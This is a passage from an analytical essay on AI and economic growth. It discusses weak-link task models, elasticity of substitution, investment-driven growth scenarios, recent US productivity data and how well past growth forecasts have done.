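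Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become so productive at their old tasks that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42% in 2023. At least 87% of productivity growth in private business would not have happened. Stopping new automation in 1987 would have removed half of later productivity growth in retail and software, 57% in motor vehicles and 20% in computers.

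These figures are uncertain because they depend on the assumed elasticity and, even more, on the AI system's estimates of the pace of automation. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss in private business falls from 87% to 57%. With 0.5, it rises to 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, people and other sources could have improved by 1.1% a year. That would explain nearly all of the growth, and machines need not have improved noticeably faster than people.

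The measurement also requires that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on their lists of tasks. Their estimates have also changed between versions. In their January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

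### What computers earn

The share of income that goes to computers is a separate check on the theory. As computing gets cheaper, buyers should spend more on it if tasks can easily replace one another, but less if tasks are weak links, even though they buy much more of it. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share stayed small over roughly the same half-century in which the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 50 million.

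The fall in computers' share supports an elasticity below 1, but not by itself one as low as 0.3. If the quality-adjusted price of computing fell fiftyfold after 2000 and computers kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share by a factor of 50^0.7, or about 15, to 0.3%. The share fell by less than a third, which would fit an elasticity of about 0.9. Either computers took over many new tasks, which pushed their share back up, or the elasticity is much closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume. We can't tell which from the share alone. The data come from a 2024 release, before most of the spending on AI data centres.

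### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti looked ahead using a model in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In the first simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth starts at 2% and reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some tasks.

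These results come from a March 2026 draft with provisional numbers, and slides that Jones presented in May show faster growth in both simulations. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still expects weak links to delay the large gains.

| Simulation | Growth rates marked on the March curve | Growth rates marked on the May curve |
|---|---|---|
| History continues | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% |
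| Machines improve like computers | 4.2%, 6.1%, 9.6% | 4.7%, 7.3%, 13.0% |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply written in July, gives the 13% as the forecast for 2040 and puts the elasticity in the newer version at 0.2. So the fast simulation now shows faster growth even though its weak links are stricter. Calibrating the same model differently can evidently change the growth forecast for 2040 by several percentage points.

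The dates in the fast simulation make more sense as a count of years from whenever machines everywhere begin improving like computers. In the March version, they are already improving that way at the start, so growth is already 4.2%. The US economy has not grown that fast, so the dates are not forecasts for the real economy.

Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens in the very long run. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks forever without reaching zero. In the slow simulation, income follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so growth figures alone could not show which case was true during that time.

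In the intermediate case, the slow simulation falls just short of the condition for an explosion. It scores 0.95, where anything above 1 would be enough, and its growth rate eventually approaches 19% a year. A score of 0.90 would give 9%. Even "business as usual" therefore leads to growth far faster than any in history, but the acceleration takes so long that it hardly matters to anyone alive today.

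### Will automation be as slow as before?

In both simulations automation speeds up, but its starting pace is based on past data. Bayesian Investor objects that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to learn skills that carry over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

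In Jones and Tonetti's own equations, automation raises growth in proportion to its pace. As long as capital keeps a constant share of income, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of output per worker, where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

| Human tasks taken over each year | Time for human tasks to halve | Added growth if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
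|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.2% (computer industry since 1987) | 17 years | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 7 years | 13% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 25% | 29% | 40% |

Doubling the pace of automation doubles its contribution to growth, while raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the contribution by only 60%. Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity, but by this calculation the pace matters more, which strengthens the objection. Someone who accepts that tasks are weak links can still expect growth near 30% if machines take over a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year.

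This pace would be very hard to keep up. At an elasticity of 0.3, ten years of it would multiply output per worker about 17-fold, and the economy would have to build or improve its machines quickly enough to match. Otherwise capital would become scarce and expensive, and growth would be lower than in the table.

Much of the disagreement about the pace concerns physical and personal work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. On this view, robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data, and ordinary hardware engineering problems hold robots back.

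The date of 2030 looks too early. Stanford HAI's 2026 report found that robots still failed at most household tasks, and a robot that works in a demonstration still has to become cheap, reliable and available by the million. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a famous 2005 desert race. But the same example shows that a physical task can stay out of reach for years and then stop being a weak link. Assuming that every task on the list will take several decades seems no better supported than assuming four years.

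Coey (2026), responding to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Real inventors can aim at the bottlenecks, and they have good reason to, because a scarce task commands a high price. This criticism is only partly convincing. Inventors had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, so the historical pace of automation already reflects it. Aiming at bottlenecks would raise that pace only if AI made inventors better at it.

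Coey also criticizes the model for omitting ways in which AI differs from earlier machines. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that mainly improves AI. It fixes how quickly research produces ideas, though AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work. It also has no separate stock of digital workers that investors could expand. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task alone, whereas AI often helps people do a task faster. If AI made nurses and electricians more productive, the weak links would improve without automation. Coey has not built a model with these features, and concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than making them work.

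### How hard are the last tasks to do without?

Economists have not directly measured σ for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, which in their model set an upper limit on σ. One literature survey argues for an average of 0.3, and other studies find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates come from the ordinary range of prices and wages. Nobody has observed what companies do when a large group of tasks becomes a thousand times cheaper while the cost of other tasks stays the same.

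Uncertainty about the elasticity matters most for the largest changes. If tasks that account for 90% of current spending became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise 2.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 32-fold at 0.6. An estimate good enough to predict the effect of a 10% fall in prices may therefore be too imprecise for changes this large.

Substitution probably also becomes easier with time, because companies can reorganise work so that they no longer need a particular task. Managers began typing their own letters, for example, so offices did not have to invent a mechanical typist. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new ways to do an old task, as when farmers moved from hand tools to ploughs and then to tractors. That lets them keep a fixed list of tasks, but it also means that a task can look indispensable until someone finds a way around it.

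Some tasks may stay human because customers want them to. Bayesian Investor argues that such tasks, like playing professional football, cannot hold back an expanding industry because building factories doesn't depend on them. That is true of factory output but not necessarily of GDP. If people spent most of their rising incomes on live sport and human carers, those services would make up most of the economy, and measured growth would slow even if factories kept expanding at the same pace.

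Permanent weak links would also allow a lot of growth before they capped output. Suppose people must always do tasks that now make up 5% of spending, and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if nothing else changes, and 72-fold if all the freed workers and capital can move to the remaining tasks. The larger rise would allow growth of almost 9% a year for fifty years. Growth stayed fast in Hanson's model with a few jobs kept for people, but that model has no such ceiling because it treats those jobs as much easier to replace.

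### Fast growth with weak links

Weak links slow growth much less in Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025). The model connects investment in chips and software to the tasks that AI can do, and those tasks to output and further investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of them. The model still treats tasks as weak links, with a default setting that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6.

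Weak links limit how much a given amount of automation can raise output, but the growth rate also depends on how fast the automation happens. At an elasticity of 0.61, making 30% of the economy infinitely productive and moving all the freed inputs elsewhere raises output about 2.5-fold. Growth averages 20% a year if that takes five years, and 1.8% if it takes fifty.

The speed in GATE comes from enormous investment. Its default simulation has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because AI that could do all work would be so valuable. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres was only about $1 trillion a year in late 2026. Potlogea and Ho themselves called the default results far too aggressive, and thought growth was extremely unlikely to reach the 23% the model gave for 2027.

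The GATE paper then adds three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. However, even after allowing for uncaptured value and investors' uncertainty, the model put AI investment in 2025 at about 15% of world output, many times the real figure. The model also leaves out the robots that manual work would need and the time companies take to adopt new technology, which tends to make its growth estimates too high, and general improvements in technology, which tends to make them too low. GATE is good evidence that weak links need not prevent fast growth when investment is huge, but it gives little reason to expect that much investment.

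Jones has since worked on a model that produces fast growth without such investment. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.5 and leave out robots. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, at a little under half the cost. Output in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is.

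The work that AI does in that scenario accounts for about 18% of the economy. If AI made that work infinitely productive, with the same elasticity and nothing else changing, the formula would give a gain of only 22%. Korinek and colleagues get a larger gain from a much smaller improvement because displaced workers move to other jobs and investors supply more capital. Faster research contributes little, partly because research still needs physical work. The extreme scenario depends heavily on companies adopting AI quickly. A 15% growth rate in one year would not by itself show that such growth could last.

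| Model | Elasticity | What machines take over | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues (March) | 0.3 | 1.7% of human tasks a year at first | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve like computers (March) | 0.3 | About 4% a year at first | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% by 2030 |
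| GATE, default settings | About 0.6 | 30% of all tasks within a few years | Over 20% |

The elasticity rises down the table, but so does the speed of automation, and speed explains more of the difference. Jones and Tonetti get growth rates of 2.5% and nearly 10% with the same elasticity. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* likewise lists three questions that separate low forecasts from high ones, and puts first the question of which jobs AI can automate. For growth to last beyond a few years, AI has to automate physical work too, because cognitive work is only about a third of the economy and the gain from automating it eventually runs out.

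In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet Jones notes that there are now more of them, on higher pay. Reading scans is only one part of the job, so cheaper readings can make the other parts more valuable. If AI learned those parts too, radiologists' wages could fall quickly after years of rising. Strong demand for radiologists today therefore shows that weak links exist in medicine, but we can't infer much from it about how long they will last.

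## What do economic data and forecasts show so far?

The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, though well within its usual range. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth. World output is growing at about 3% a year, about as fast as before the first chatbots.

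Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to AI's effect on the economy. The table uses figures for US businesses outside farming from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
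| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade and is now close to its average since the Second World War. The quarterly figure of 4.9% is the highest since 2020, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 3.6%, so single quarters deserve little weight. Part of the recovery also came from a revision in early 2026, when the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

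Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. The models of explosive growth rely on machines building more machines, and there is no sign of that in factories yet.

### Building AI and using it

National accounts count a data centre as investment when a company builds it, whether or not it proves useful. Construction can therefore raise growth for years before AI raises productivity. This construction reflects what investors expect from AI, and they may be wrong.

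The effect of construction on growth depends on how much spending rises, not on its level. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If that is 70% more than in 2025, the increase is about $300 billion, or roughly 1% of US output. The boost to US growth would be smaller, because some of the money goes to data centres abroad and to imported chips, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. If the four companies spent another $730 billion in 2027, the direct contribution to growth would be zero, even though they would be building as fast as before.

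Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, listed AI investment and rising technology shares among the main supports for US growth in 2025. It found only tentative signs that AI had slightly raised productivity. Edwards (2026) reports in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* that the firm also calculated that companies' investment in equipment would have fallen without AI, which suggests that most businesses were not buying equipment in expectation of a boom.

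Revenue is a more direct measure of use. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July 2026, up from about $30 billion seven months earlier. This is very fast growth, but $100 billion is still less than 0.1% of world output and about a tenth of what the world spends each year on AI chips and data centres. Revenue could understate the benefit of AI, since customers may gain far more than they pay, or overstate it where companies are paying for trials that produce nothing useful.

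Workers' reports of time saved give another estimate. Zacks, an investment research firm, relays figures from a Federal Reserve database in which the time saved by AI rose from about 1.4% to 2.1% of all US working time. If people used every saved hour to produce more, that increase would raise output per hour by about 0.7% in total. That matters when productivity grows by 2% a year, but it is far too little to transform the economy. Such self-reports can be unreliable, and programmers' estimates were badly wrong in METR's experiment. The figures also miss work that AI agents do without saving any particular employee time.

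Some economists already see a larger effect. An economist at the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication industries had risen while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth" (Fortune, 2026). But these industries also sell the chips, software and cloud computing that the AI boom needs. Higher demand for those products can raise output per worker even if the workers don't use AI.

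### Why the gains might be late or hidden

Earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. AI Frontiers puts the delay at about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers. The first factories to use electricity often replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar path. US productivity growth was about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, rose to around 3% for a decade, and then slowed again. In a 2024 book that FAI quotes, Kurzweil called the slowdown since the internet revolution one of the great economic mysteries.

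Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall at first. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI, so output drops to 95. The next year all 100 work in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 16%, although the real gain is 10%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Because of it, weak early figures can understate the gains from AI, and the first strong figures can overstate them.

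AI may spread faster than electricity did because it is delivered over existing networks and can help with its own installation. Still, the history of electricity and computers offers limited support for explosive growth. Both raised economic growth by a percentage point or two, after a delay. Forecasters could also defend any prediction that has not yet come true by saying that the benefits of AI are similarly delayed.

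Official statistics may also miss some benefits. In Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus considered how much productivity growth from information technology they could be hiding. Businesses bought 77% of it, and any benefit to them should appear in what they produce. Consumers' purchases were about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth for these products by 10 percentage points a year, total growth would be too low by

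2.5% × 10% = 0.25 percentage points

Nordhaus printed 0.025, a tenth of the correct figure. His estimate for free internet services is also too low. He assumed that each of 245 million adults spent half an hour a day on personal internet use and gained $9 an hour from it. That comes to about $400 billion a year, not the $135 billion he gave, and adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over twenty years. The corrected errors would matter in a debate about 1% or 2% growth, but they could not hide growth of 20%.

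Free chatbots create the same problem now. If they were worth $500 a year to every American adult, the accounts would be missing about 0.4% of GDP in total.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus mainly asked whether an "economic singularity" was approaching, which he defined in practice as growth above 20% a year. In his model, machines improve at a constant rate and can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Capital then earns a growing share of income. Once that share is close to 100%, the economy behaves much like Trammell and Korinek's economy of machines that build machines, and growth keeps rising because the machines keep improving. In his simulation, with machines improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth took about 70 years to become explosive, mostly because capital's share rose slowly.

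The model predicts several changes that should be visible beforehand. The 2015 paper tested for seven of these changes and found two. Nordhaus's 2017 draft replaced some of the tests, and Nordhaus (2021) is the published version. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of the final six tests, along with other indicators.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's finding in 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
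|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, about 1 | Left out: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Left out: could go either way |
| Computers, software and research make up more of all capital | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
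| Hidden productivity growth | No | Left out: no regular data |

The 2015 version also tested whether wages were growing faster. The model predicts that they will, because the economy grows so much that wages speed up even though workers get a shrinking share of it. Real pay grew 1.8% a year from 1960 to 1990 but only 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013. On a slightly different measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so this test still fails.

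In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share reached 80%. He extrapolated the rise in that share at 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 80% in about 2100. By the third quarter of 2026, labour's share had fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. The remaining 47.3%, which covers everything other than labour, would reach 80% in about 2096 at the same pace, only about four years earlier than Nordhaus's projection.

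It is unclear whether machines caused the latest fall in labour's share. On a measure from Haver Analytics that excludes taxes on production and imports, the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but AI had not pushed it lower by early 2026. Higher tariffs could explain part of the difference between the measures, because they send more of the price of goods to the government.

Stanford's tracker rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The researchers conclude that there is no decisive evidence. To rate an indicator, they fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one higher than 80% counts as mild.

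Six of the twelve indicators pass the 80% mark, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. But an indicator can pass just by continuing an old upward trend. The researchers say this is true of the two strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets. The mild signals from electricity generation, which has picked up slightly, and real interest rates are more interesting. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Heavy government borrowing would also push rates up.

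These tests are better at ruling out a transformation already under way than at predicting a sudden one. *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson's reply to Nordhaus, notes that the rate of innovation in the model never changes. The tests are designed to detect a gradual shift towards capital, but in Hanson's account machines could become cheap enough to take over many jobs at about the same time. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon. On economic arguments alone, they put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance that it would come early.

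### Forecasts from 0.1 to 30 points

In a May 2026 review in AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk found forecasts that AI would add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The table adds two 2024 estimates by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and compares each result with an economy that grows by 2% a year.

| Forecast | Points added to annual growth | Extra output after ten years |
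|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| OECD | About 0.5 | 5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from studies of tasks | 0.68 (median) | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16% |
| Korinek's fastest scenario, if its peak rate lasted | 16 | 330% |
| Top of the range | 30 | 1,200% |

Acemoglu's figure of 0.71% is a total for ten years, while Korinek's 18% is growth in one year. As annual rates, they differ by a factor of more than 200, not the 25 that Shenk describes.

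Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplied three numbers. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, companies would find it profitable in 23% of those within ten years, and it would cut the cost of each by about 15%:

20% × 23% × 15.4% = 0.71%

The 23% came from a study of computer vision. Roodman estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year, so more tasks must now be worth automating. But even with much higher inputs, such as 60%, 80% and 30%, the gain would be 14.4% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year. More optimistic assumptions about today's tasks can't bring the result to 30% growth, because the formula leaves out new investment by a richer economy and faster research.

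Acemoglu also separates easy tasks from hard ones. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. For hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring someone, he expects AI mainly to imitate average human performance. Anton Korinek instead treats difficulty as a continuous range and expects AI to keep progressing to harder tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle this disagreement, because proofs are easy to check.

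Forecasts in the middle of the range depend more on how quickly companies and institutions change. The OECD expects licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption, while Goldman Sachs expects profits to pay for the necessary investment and retraining. Shenk cites Census Bureau data showing AI use below 10% in most US sectors, which supports the OECD's view for now.

The highest forecasts depend on AI automating research as well. Otherwise AI may make the economy larger without permanently raising its growth rate. For example, output might rise by an extra 20% over a decade, after which growth would return to 2%. Shenk found no upturn in patents per American researcher, and drug approvals were taking as long as before. Those measures respond slowly and predate the wave of mathematical results in the autumn.

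### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, AI scored 82%, 20 points above the forecast.

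Forecasting errors grew in 2026. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

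Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that about five months early. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, which developers can raise by training a model for the test, because it depends on customers choosing to pay.

By contrast, forecasts of faster economic growth have been inaccurate so far. Kurzweil expected US growth to exceed 3.5% regularly, Hanson's median date for a new growth era was about 2025, and GATE's default settings gave 23% growth for 2027. A forecast of 2% productivity growth that ignored AI would have been more accurate than any of these.

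The two records are compatible while AI remains a tiny part of the economy. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year from $100 billion, it would reach $2.7 trillion by mid-2029, more than 2% of current world output. Sales that large would be easy to see in the growth figures, unless AI mostly replaced things customers already bought.
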